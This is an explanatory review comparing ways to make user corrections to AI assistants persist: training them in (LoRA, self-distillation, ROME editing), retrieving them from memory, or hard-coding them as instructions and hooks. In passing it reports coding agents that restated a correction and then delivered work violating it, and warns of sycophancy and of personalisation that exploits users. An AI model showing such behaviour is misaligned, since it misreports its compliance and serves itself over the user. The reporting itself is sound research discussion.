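# Whether personalised corrections to AI models should be trained in, retrieved or hard-coded

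## What a personalised correction is and where it can be kept

A personalised correction is feedback from one user that an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, should behave differently from now on. Telling the assistant usually fixes its next answer, but whether the correction lasts into later conversations depends on where it is kept. These assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers can train the correction into the model, store it in a memory outside the model and retrieve it when it looks relevant, or hard-code it as a standing instruction or a program that checks the model's output.

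### Two corrections from an analyst

A financial analyst who uses an assistant to write reports on client companies might give it two corrections. The first is to report quarterly recurring revenue (QRR), the subscription income that repeats from quarter to quarter, for enterprise (large corporate) clients. The second is to put "USD" next to every amount. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) use versions of both in *Decision Context* to explain why corrections are harder to carry forward than facts.

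The QRR correction is conditional and concerns content. It changes which figure the report contains, but only for some clients. If the qualifier "for enterprise clients" is lost when the correction is summarised or stored, the assistant will report QRR for small businesses too. The USD correction is general and concerns format. It applies wherever an amount appears, but a request for a summary of Beta Inc.'s quarter contains nothing that resembles it, so a search for relevant notes may well miss it. It also has exceptions, since the analyst presumably doesn't want "USD" next to a sum in euros.

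### What counts as a correction

A correction specifies how the assistant should behave in future. A fact about the user, such as "The analyst covers software companies", may help the assistant but doesn't call for any change in its behaviour. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It presents a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run programs on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also separates the two in the notes it writes for itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, "user" notes hold the user's role, expertise and working preferences, while "feedback" notes hold corrections and approaches the user has confirmed.

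A correction can easily become a statement of preference when it is stored. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user complains that the agent has left debug files behind again and tells it to clean them up before stopping. Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, records that the user prefers debug files gone before a task ends. This record is no longer an instruction, and it includes no test for whether the agent has complied.

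A one-off request is easier to tell from a lasting correction when the user says how long it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires when the refactor is done, while the same ban "in this project" should last as long as the project does. If the analyst asks for annual figures "this time", the QRR correction still applies to later requests, but asking for them "from now on" replaces it. Users often leave such words out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists telling temporary preferences from lasting ones among the open problems of personalisation.

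Designers use different rules of thumb when a correction is not marked as permanent or temporary. The system of Zhou and colleagues accepts a single clear statement, but creates no lasting rule if it cannot work out the behaviour or the scope (the cases the correction should apply to). Anthropic advises users to write an instruction down when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, which treats repetition as a sign that the correction should last. Either way, the decision comes early. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to choose what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

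Changes meant for all users differ from personalised corrections. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model to give the kind they prefer, so everyone gets the same style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of raters who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. A model that learns from the average becomes direct, which doesn't suit the 40%. This kind of training can also use users' own conversations. OpenAI may use ChatGPT chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user leaves on the setting "Improve the model for everyone". Such training is a poor way to meet one analyst's request for "USD" next to amounts, because it could also change the answers given to people who don't want that, such as a user in Berlin.

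Some behaviour should not be personalised. Gârbacea considers style, tone, length and format clearly suitable for personalisation, but holds that factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. The USD correction is clearly suitable. The QRR correction is closer to the limit, because the analyst may choose which measure to report but not its value. Many corrections also belong to a team rather than a person. If one analyst wants QRR and a colleague wants annual recurring revenue, an assistant that serves both has to keep track of who asked for which.

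### How users give feedback

Corrections come mixed with other reactions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts those reactions into five kinds, following earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The analyst might phrase each kind as follows.

| Kind of feedback | What the analyst might write | What the assistant can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Acme's recurring revenue, by quarter" | The fix, if it compares the two requests |
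| Pointing out an error and giving the fix | "No, use QRR for enterprise clients" | The fix itself |
| Pointing out an error without the fix | "That revenue figure is wrong" | That something is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Which revenue measure is this?" | What the answer left out |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | That the answer was acceptable, though not which part of it |

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 real conversations. In the later stages of a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Even people find the categories hard to apply consistently. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers also define the kinds differently. *User Feedback Provides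 a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) classifies "Are you sure?" as clarification, whereas Liu and colleagues use that term for a request for missing information. Praise can also be misleading. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for not refusing improper requests.

None of the five kinds indicates how long the feedback should apply. "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" points out an error and gives the fix, but it has no bearing on next week's work. Liu and colleagues did not need to decide how long feedback should apply, because they wanted feedback that could improve a model for everyone. A system that serves one user has to judge this separately, and may have to do so when the user has edited a draft or asked for a new one without saying what was wrong.

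### Weights and context

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them. Training sets them, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, retrieved notes and the conversation so far. When the analyst types the QRR correction, it becomes part of the context, so the model rereads it before each later reply in that conversation.

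A correction made in one conversation isn't in the context of the next. Vahdat and Vaezipoor describe a security analyst who teaches an agent three habits one day and has to teach it the same three the next morning. A correction can also disappear within a session. When a session grows long, Claude Code can replace the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that an instruction given only in conversation may not survive this, whereas the agent rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. Persistence means that a correction still changes behaviour in later sessions without the user repeating it, and this requires storing the correction somewhere. The stored correction must then act on the model through its weights or its context, or on the output after the model has written it.

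### The three places

Training puts the correction in the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In the analyst's case, these would be reports that give QRR for enterprise clients and other measures for other clients, all with "USD" beside the amounts. To avoid altering the whole model for each user, developers can freeze it and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Self-distillation trains the model to act without the correction in its context as it does when the correction is there. Model editing changes a few weights directly to try to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. After any of these, the correction still applies when the analyst opens an empty conversation, but it no longer exists as a sentence that anyone can read. Ziems and colleagues add that personal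 training needs a lot of data from each user, risks fitting that data too closely, and takes more computation than the alternatives.

A retrieval memory stores corrections as entries outside the model. When a request comes in, a search compares it with the entries and copies any that appear relevant into the context. The Mem0 set-up that Zhou and colleagues tested fetched up to five for each task. ChatGPT works partly this way, since it can draw on saved memories and past chats, and OpenAI says that it selects the available information relevant to a response. The model's weights don't change, and users of current assistants can generally open and edit the saved entries. However, a stored correction has no effect unless the search finds it. Ziems and colleagues point out that a retriever may match on shared keywords and miss what the user needs, and that a store with few entries can't personalise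 much.

"Hard-coded" covers two arrangements, fixed instructions and coded checks. Fixed instructions are text that goes into the context of every conversation, such as a system prompt written by the developer, ChatGPT's custom instructions, or the project file that Claude Code reads when it starts. The correction is always there, so no search has to find it, but the model may still fail to follow it. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats such files as context and that strict compliance is not guaranteed. For anything that must happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that runs at a set point whatever the model decides. A hook can serve as a coded check, which is a test outside the model's answering process that accepts the output, blocks it or sends it back. A short script could catch most dollar amounts that lack "USD". The QRR correction is harder to check, since the script would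 have to identify which clients count as enterprise and which of several figures is QRR. The system of Zhou and colleagues writes purely programmatic checks only for rules without conditions or exceptions. Where a rule needs interpretation, it uses a language model to judge the output, and that model can be wrong.

Real products mix these arrangements. Claude Code loads the index of its own notes at the start of every session, like a fixed instruction, and opens the detailed notes only when it needs them, like a retrieval memory. Either way, the model reads the entry as text in its context, so in practice a memory differs from a fixed instruction mostly in what determines whether the text is included.

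### How to compare them

Five questions separate the methods, and a correction can do well on one of them and badly on the next.

Obeying a correction later involves both persistence and compliance, which is the share of applicable cases in which the model's behaviour follows the correction. If twenty of next month's reports contain dollar amounts and fifteen of them show "USD" throughout, compliance is 75%.

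A correction should apply to the right cases. The analyst may have given the QRR correction while working on one client, Acme, and expects it to hold for Beta, an enterprise client the assistant has never seen. Applying it to a corner shop would be over-generalisation, the use of a correction outside its scope.

A correction can damage behaviour it was not meant to change. Training on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or corrections. Many small updates, or one very long conversation, can produce drift, a gradual and unintended change in behaviour. Memories and instructions can also do harm. Vahdat and Vaezipoor warn that a rule that is applied in the wrong case can leave an agent worse off than it would be with no memory, and that a benchmark that scores only the cases a rule targets will not detect this harm.

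The user should be able to change a correction. The analyst may switch to annual figures, add an exception for one client, or want the whole correction removed. A method that learns a correction quickly but can't change or remove it later is useful mainly for stable preferences.

Any mechanism that lets a user change an assistant's lasting behaviour may also let someone else change it. Other people can write to a shared project, so Claude Code asks for approval before the project's instruction file can pull in files from outside the project. Personalisation can also harm the user. Gârbacea fears systems that learn a person's biases and vulnerabilities well enough to exploit them, or that slowly shift the person's preferences towards what suits the system's owner. A milder failure is sycophancy, in which the assistant pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

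### What the usual tests measure

Much of the research on personalisation tests recall or imitation rather than whether a model obeys a correction. According to *DolphinBench* (2026), tests of assistants' memory began as question answering about past conversations and have largely stayed that way. An assistant asked "Which currency label does the analyst want?" can tell that there is something to look up. A request for the Beta report contains no such cue, so the assistant has to remember the label unprompted. The gains of 15–30% that Gârbacea cites in favour of personalisation come from LaMP, a benchmark built largely on predicting what a person would write from what that person wrote before, so a model could do well on it without ever being given a correction.

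Some newer benchmarks come closer. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give corrections on one company and test on another. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs sequences of fresh sessions in which later tasks depend on an earlier correction that nobody repeats, and some sequences include exceptions that expire. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) gives a model a rule with one to three examples, then fifteen misleading turns of conversation, then a new task that it must get right on the first attempt. Even these benchmarks seldom test everything an assistant needs in daily use, which includes remembering both facts about the user and how to work with them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) finds that benchmarks rarely test both kinds of memory.

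Scores for recall and obedience differ where developers report them separately. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's 2026 scores for ChatGPT's memory as 82.8% for factual recall and 71.3% for adherence to preferences. A high recall score is therefore weak evidence that the analyst will get "USD" next to the amounts. Zhou and colleagues watched coding agents retrieve a correction, repeat it in their plans and then hand over work that violated it.

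## The case for training corrections into the model

People who want corrections trained into the weights start from a limit of today's assistants, which "learn nothing from their conversations with users" once released, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Many consider its absence one of the main obstacles to general-purpose AI, or even the main one, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

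### Who argues for it

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their job. They learn from feedback, and they can learn how the next lab prepares its slides too. The analyst's corrections are similar, since no developer will collect a dataset on how one person likes revenue reported. But Patel's argument is for learning from feedback, which a model might do with a good set of notes instead of training. The argument also counts against any training that needs an engineer for each correction.

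Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. One user's working habits are a small part of that world that the developer couldn't have included before release. Others hesitate to train corrections in, in large part because repeated training can damage what a model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton makes the bold claim that this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

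Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin's plans come closer to personalised corrections. Their company, Engram, trains models for individual teams and works with partners such as Notion and Microsoft. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin imagines a world where "everybody has their own model". She says much of what people want a model to learn is private, and some of it conflicts because companies and people do the same task differently. Developers of a single shared model have little reason to train in this kind of information. Biderman compares today's memory systems to sticky notes. He would keep the notes, but he also wants the model to gain new intuition about how things should be done, as a person does by the next morning at work.

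### What weights offer that text doesn't

A correction stored as text takes up context whenever the assistant uses it, while a trained one needs more computation at the start but adds nothing for the model to read later. Biderman, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says that training can cut the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model processes by a factor of 100, and that a trained model might use 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best frontier models 100,000. Savings of that size come from no longer having to search and reread company documents. The analyst's two corrections fit into about thirty words, so training them in would save almost no tokens. The argument is stronger for a user with hundreds of corrections, or one whose preferences show only in years of past work. Gârbacea points out that a system has to summarise a long history to fit it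 into the context, and loses information when it does.

A trained model also uses the same altered weights for every request, so it doesn't depend on a search that could miss the USD correction. The model can still fail to follow the correction, because training makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The most interesting argument is that training can pick up habits the user has never put into words. The analyst may always move the bad news to the top of a draft and cut the opening paragraph, without telling the assistant to do either. A person or a model must notice such a habit before it can become a note, but training doesn't require anyone to identify it first. Gârbacea adds that prompts can steer surface behaviour but don't easily change how a model reasons.

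*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared training with retrieval on the writing of 50 authors. For each author, Deng trained an adapter on past text and set up a system that retrieved up to five passages from the same text. Deng then measured the probability each system assigned to unseen text by that author. On average, the adapter made each token about 60% more probable than the unpersonalised model did, while retrieval made it about 6% more probable. The adapter did better for all 50 authors. When AI judges compared text generated by the two systems, they preferred the adapter's in only about 60% of pairings, so its advantage is harder to see in finished text than in the probabilities.

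The adapter's advantage also depends heavily on the model. Deng got these results with Qwen3-4B, but when the experiment was repeated on Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage in style nearly disappeared.

Deng also found a drawback to the adapter. In a second test on 50 invented users, the systems had to recognise when a user had never mentioned something, such as a peanut allergy. Retrieval did so 99% of the time and the adapter 8.7%. Part of the gap came from an instruction to admit ignorance, which only the retrieval system had. With the same instruction, the adapter reached 53.3%. An assistant that has absorbed the analyst's style may also invent preferences they never expressed, and there is no entry to check them against.

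### One adapter per user

Most proposals for personal weights use LoRA adapters because they are small. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves this matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it. At rank 8, the first reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and the second expands those 8 back to 4,096. The model then adds the result to the original matrix's output. The two thin matrices have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix.

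These savings make personal weights practical to store. If a model has 32 layers and LoRA adapts two such matrices in each, one user's adapter has about 4.2 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 8.4 megabytes, while a full copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Adapters for a million users would need 8.4 terabytes, compared with 14,000 terabytes for full copies.

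Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, built an early version called One PEFT Per User (OPPU), where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They argued that OPPU gives users ownership, because they could keep both their history and the adapter trained on it, whereas retrieval sends their history to a company's central model. They also argued that retrieval works badly when nothing in a user's past resembles the new request.

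The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on other people's data to teach it each task, then trained an adapter on one user's history. They tested it on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a person would write or choose. On movie tagging, accuracy was 47.8% without personalisation, 60.0% with the adapter alone, 62.2% with four retrieved records and 64.5% with both. Across all seven tasks, adding the adapter to retrieval improved scores by an average of about 2.5% in relative terms, so retrieval alone already provided much of the benefit.

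To test the second argument, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 past records least similar to each request. The USD correction poses roughly this problem. On a task of identifying which paper a researcher had cited, retrieval's score fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, worse than with no personalisation, while the adapter's stayed at 68.3%. However, retrieval beat the adapter at rewriting tweets in the user's style, even with the dissimilar records. The test users were the 100 with the longest histories for each task, and few people would give an assistant that much to learn from.

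Llama-2 is now a very old model, but *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, October 2026) tested the same method on SmolLM3-3B, a newer model with 3 billion weights, using rank-8 adapters. Personal adapters gave a large gain on only one of the seven tasks, movie tagging, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8%. On news categorisation, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.1%, and on two of the writing tasks the scores fell slightly.

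Even the gain on movie tagging was uneven. The 12.7-point rise is an average over queries, so it mostly reflects people with many queries. The average gain per user was 3.0 points. People with fewer than 100 past records gained between 0 and 4 points, while the eight people with 100 or more gained 17. The gain does seem to depend on training with the user's own history, because an adapter trained on somebody else's added only 1.2 points. But a new user with a handful of corrections would fall in the under-100 group, which gained least.

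The study mainly tested whether the training could happen on the phone itself, so that private messages and documents never leave it. This worked, and adapters trained on an iPhone 17 Pro came within one percentage point of those trained on a server. For the movie-tagging users, who had a median of 36 records, training took a median of three minutes. A history of 405 longer records took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge, and one of 987 records emptied a full battery before training finished. The phone heats up and slows to about half its initial speed. Apple's operating system also requires the app to stay open with the screen on, so training can't run in the background overnight unless Apple changes its rules.

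*DPPM* (October 2026) avoids a separate training run for each user by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a user's history and produce the adapter's weights directly. The system divides the history into segments, compresses each one, combines the results in chronological order and decodes them into an adapter. The assistant can then answer without any of the history in its context. In principle, this could turn a new correction into weights quickly, although the compression would have to preserve qualifiers such as "for enterprise clients".

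Nearly all of this research trains on records of what users did, and a correction is a different kind of data. A LaMP user has dozens or hundreds of records, each a finished example, while the QRR correction is a single sentence. To teach it by ordinary fine-tuning, someone would first have to write example reports.

### Learning from the user's next message

Self-distillation avoids the need to write those examples. A model can usually follow a correction it has just read, so its outputs can be used to train the same model to respond that way without seeing the correction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies this to ordinary conversations with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

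The model answers a request, and the user writes a follow-up. The system then adds the follow-up to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It doesn't ask the model for a new answer. Instead, it goes through the old answer token by token and measures how probable the model finds each token now that it has seen the follow-up. For each token it computes an advantage:

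advantage = log [ p(token | task, follow-up) / p(token | task) ]

The vertical bar means "given", and each probability also depends on the earlier tokens in the answer. If the follow-up makes a token more probable, the advantage is positive, and training makes the model more likely to write that token. If the follow-up makes it less probable, the advantage is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write it.

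In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers that yes, water is wet, in a full sentence, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Token in the answer | Probability given the task | Probability given the task and the follow-up | Advantage (natural log) |
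|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |

The model had the right first word, so training hardly changes the probability of "YES". Training penalises the comma by far the most, because the answer should have stopped there, and the user didn't have to say which part was wrong. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering the comma's probability raises that of other options, including ending the answer.

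Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the advantage for a whole answer equals the user's hidden satisfaction with it, minus a normalising term. The assumptions are strong, so the experiments are better evidence.

The main personalisation test used Qwen3-4B, which was trained to write summaries for a simulated user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, the figure was over 95%. The system updated the weights after every 16 interactions, so the first result took only about three updates. The trained model also matched, and sometimes beat, an untrained copy that had the user's full profile in its context. This suggests that learning from reactions can work as well as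 being told the preference outright, at least with a small model. Training might add less to a model that follows written instructions better.

After 250 interactions, the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon reversed its behaviour too, but it needed further interactions to do so, whereas the owner of a text note can change it in one step.

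In another test, they trained Qwen3-8B on three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The simulated user disliked emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and long or heavily formatted answers. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. All three preferences favour plainer answers, so this test is easier than one with corrections that conflict or that apply to different clients.

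Other language models played these users, with instructions to comment briefly and only on the preference being tested. Real users give feedback less reliably. Qwen3-8B played the users for the summaries and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the three preferences. The same models also acted as judges and were instructed to ignore factual correctness, so a short, casual summary with the wrong figures could win.

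SDPO can ignore messages that aren't feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the advantages for the email were close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the change of subject. Telling temporary requests from lasting ones is harder, because the formula doesn't include how long a request should apply. When another user asked for an email to be rewritten in a formal, professional tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large penalties. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write future work emails more formally as a result. That is useful if the user always wants formal emails, but this user may only have been writing to a difficult client.

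The researchers used real conversations to test whether SDPO could improve a model for everyone. They trained on 14,000 conversations, each with at least one follow-up. For Qwen3-8B, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and the score on a test of instruction-following rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on both but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding tasks. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to copy the assistant's answers in those conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Users had often been unhappy with those answers, some of which came from older, weaker models. The experiment shows that a model can learn from real follow-ups, but not that it can learn one real person's corrections.

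A follow-up study, *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different weakness of SDPO, which is that nobody can tell what the model has learned. In this method, the model writes hypotheses about the user as sentences, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence comes in. During training, the teaching and learning versions of the model both receive these hypotheses, and the teaching version also receives the user's next message.

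One of the paper's tests comes close to testing the argument about unspoken habits. Simulated travellers chose between flights without explaining their choices, and the model had to predict the next one. With the past choices in its context, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was right 41.7% of the time. Adding written hypotheses raised this to 46.8%, and adding training as well raised it to 76.0%. Self-distillation without hypotheses reached 74.4%, so most of the improvement came from the training.

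The training data for this result came from 624 users, and each user's choices or hypotheses still reached the model as text. Training may therefore mainly have taught the model how to work out preferences from choices, a skill that would help with any user. This supports training models to be better at personalisation more than it supports storing each person's corrections in the weights. Hwang and colleagues also gave the finished hypotheses to the untrained model, and its accuracy rose to 53.6%, so part of the benefit could be carried over as readable text.

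Their results also cast some doubt on how well plain self-distillation works over time. In a test with explicit feedback over 250 interactions, it did well at first but got worse later, while the version with hypotheses stayed stable. They also warn that a model trained on users' reactions may learn to agree with users, not just to suit their preferences.

### Editing a single behaviour

The best-known method of model editing is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to change facts. One of their examples makes the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris. They found that certain layers in the middle of the model act somewhat like a lookup table. When the model reaches the end of the words "Space Needle", a list of numbers (a vector) goes into the layer as a key, and the layer's matrix turns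 it into a value that carries information about the building. ROME changes the matrix so that this key leads to a different value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the layer's original matrix, and W′ is the edited one.
- k is the key for the subject. ROME takes it from the model's own activity at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that come before the name.
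- v is the new value. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its other ideas about what the Space Needle is as close as possible to the original.
- C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and it shapes the edit so that it disturbs those keys as little as possible.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

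Wk is the layer's current output for the subject, and v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and that one. The denominator is a single number that scales the change. When the new matrix is applied to k, the fraction's numerator and denominator cancel, so the result is exactly v. Any other key q receives the same change multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). If this factor is 0.1, q gets a tenth of the change, and if it is 0, q gets none. The change is called "rank-one" because one column and one row of numbers determine all of it, as in a rank-1 adapter merged into the model.

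In a test of 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. But the method needs a subject with a key, and many corrections have no such subject. For example, "Put USD next to every amount" applies to any amount in any report. For the QRR correction, the key would have to differ between enterprise clients and small businesses, including clients the assistant has never encountered.

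Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt model editing to individual users in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*. Their framework, Personalization Editing, turns each preference into a subject and a target. For example, if a user with a severe peanut allergy asks about restaurants in Thailand, the subject is "restaurants" and the target is "peanut-free". The framework can then apply ROME or another editing method, including fine-tuning restricted to a small part of the model. The subject-target format is tidy, but it leaves little room for conditions and exceptions.

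To test it, they built a benchmark called User Preference Question Answering (UPQA) from more than 1,000 user attributes. For a user whose favourite food is ice cream, the benchmark includes a direct question ("What's my food preference?"), a rephrased version, an indirect question ("What should I have for dessert tonight?") and a request for a product recommendation. ROME did well on the direct question used for the edit but failed on the other three types. This may be because a question in different words can produce a different key, and under the formula, a key that has little in common with k gets little of the edit.

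Huang and colleagues partly fixed this by editing a cluster of similar terms together, such as "hobby", "pastime" and "leisure activity". This improved answers to rephrased and indirect questions, and about three terms gave most of the benefit. A fine-tuning method that trains only on the target answer generalised better than ROME and was faster, taking about 0.2 seconds per edit compared with 2 seconds for ROME and 13.6 for LoRA.

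Huang and colleagues also tested whether preferences last through ten turns of unrelated conversation. The edited models still showed awareness of the preference at the end. Models that had only read it at the start of the conversation did so less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. This is some of the most direct evidence for storing preferences in a model's weights instead of supplying them as text, but the comparison is narrow. The prompted models got no reminder, and the researchers didn't test a retrieval system, which could have put the preference next to the question. They also gave credit for acknowledging a preference, which an assistant can do without complying with it.

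In the tests, editing changed scores for general knowledge, maths and reasoning only slightly, averaged over five edits. A user who corrects an assistant for years would need many more edits, and repeated edits can interfere with one another.

The larger problem is that UPQA mostly tests personal facts and tastes, such as "I have a dog" and "I love to ride my bike", so a model can score well by recalling the right word. It includes nothing like "use QRR, but only for enterprise clients", which requires the model to change how it does a task and to recognise when the correction doesn't apply.

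## The case for retrieving corrections from a memory

A text memory can store the QRR correction together with its condition, "for enterprise clients". Conditions are hard to express in a model edit, but a language model can usually follow one in its prompt. People who favour retrieval would therefore leave the model unchanged and concentrate on supplying the right correction when it applies.

### Why keep corrections as text

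Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, argues in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (December 2025) that agents should learn in "token space", meaning the text a model reads as opposed to its weights. Letta wants agents to keep refining and consolidating what they have stored, rather than adding notes until the context overflows. It also expects agents that carry their memories from one model to the next to outlast any single model. An adapter only fits the model it was trained on, so a developer who trained the analyst's corrections into one would have to repeat the training for each new model.

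Several research papers make a similar case. *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) describes learning in the weights as promising but delicate, because further training entangles a model's knowledge with its skills. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company with its own memory system, add the cost of training equipment and of repeating safety tests after every update. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) warns that fine-tuning a model for each user could undo the assurance its safety tests gave. The argument from safety tests is weaker than it sounds, because notes also change a model's behaviour, and nobody ran the tests with one user's notes in the context.

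With retrieval, the analyst can open the QRR entry, extend it to public-sector clients or delete it, and the change applies to the next request. Retrieval also works with closed-weight models, since it only needs to send them text. Each user can have a separate store, so one analyst's QRR rule doesn't affect the colleague who wants annual recurring revenue. Private adapters also keep users' corrections separate, but the analyst couldn't read or edit one.

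### From a message to an answer

Vahdat and Vaezipoor divide the work of a memory into capture, storage, retrieval and insertion. The QRR correction can get lost at any of these steps.

To capture a correction, the system first has to detect it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's software searches the user's next message for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model when this search is inconclusive. A remark like "Oh, and include the USD symbol" contains none of those words and is easy to overlook. The user may also need several attempts, asking first for recurring revenue, then quarterly figures, then enterprise clients only. Their strongest system groups such messages into a chain that ends when the user accepts the result. A language model then turns the chain into one rule, such as "Report QRR for enterprise clients".

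The system stores the rule with the name of the person who gave it and the point in the work where it would have prevented the mistake. It also stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the analyst later switches to annual figures, the new rule replaces the old one.

Suppose the analyst now asks for a summary of revenue at Beta Inc., an enterprise client. One search compares the request's embedding with the stored embeddings, and another matches shared keywords, in this case "enterprise" and "client". The QRR rule should rank high in both.

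Finally, the system copies the best matches into the context. The simplest version adds them at the start, under a label such as "relevant past context". This can miss a rule about enterprise clients if the request doesn't mention that Beta is one and the agent only finds out later from a database. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's strongest system therefore searches again after each tool call, so it can retrieve a rule once the agent has found the data that trigger it.

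### How a search misses the "USD" rule

The two searches score entries on different scales, so their scores can't simply be added. Vahdat and Vaezipoor use reciprocal rank fusion, which combines each entry's ranks in the two lists:

score = 1 / (60 + embedding rank) + 1 / (60 + keyword rank)

The constant 60 stops a single first place from deciding the result, because first place in a list adds 0.0164 to the score and tenth place still adds 0.0143. The analyst's two rules might score as follows for the Beta request, using invented ranks.

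| Rule | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRR for enterprise clients | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 | 0.033 |
| "USD" next to every amount | 40 | 55 | 1/100 + 1/115 | 0.019 |

If the system inserts the top five entries, the model doesn't receive the "USD" rule. In a store of 100 entries, the twenty that rank highest by embedding will all outscore it, however low they rank in the keyword search. The next request will probably miss the rule too, so the analyst will keep getting amounts without "USD" even though the rule is stored.

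The search compares rules with the request, but whether a format rule applies depends on the answer, which hasn't been written yet. The "USD" rule applies to a pricing email or a table of salaries as well as to the Beta report, so it doesn't resemble any particular kind of request. The QRR rule is easier to match with a request because it includes the name of its subject.

Inserting more entries would solve the problem only if the system inserted dozens, and then the search would save little. Vahdat and Vaezipoor instead label each rule as format or content and insert the format rules before the agent starts work. This is sensible, but it makes the "USD" rule almost a fixed instruction.

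### Early memories of user feedback

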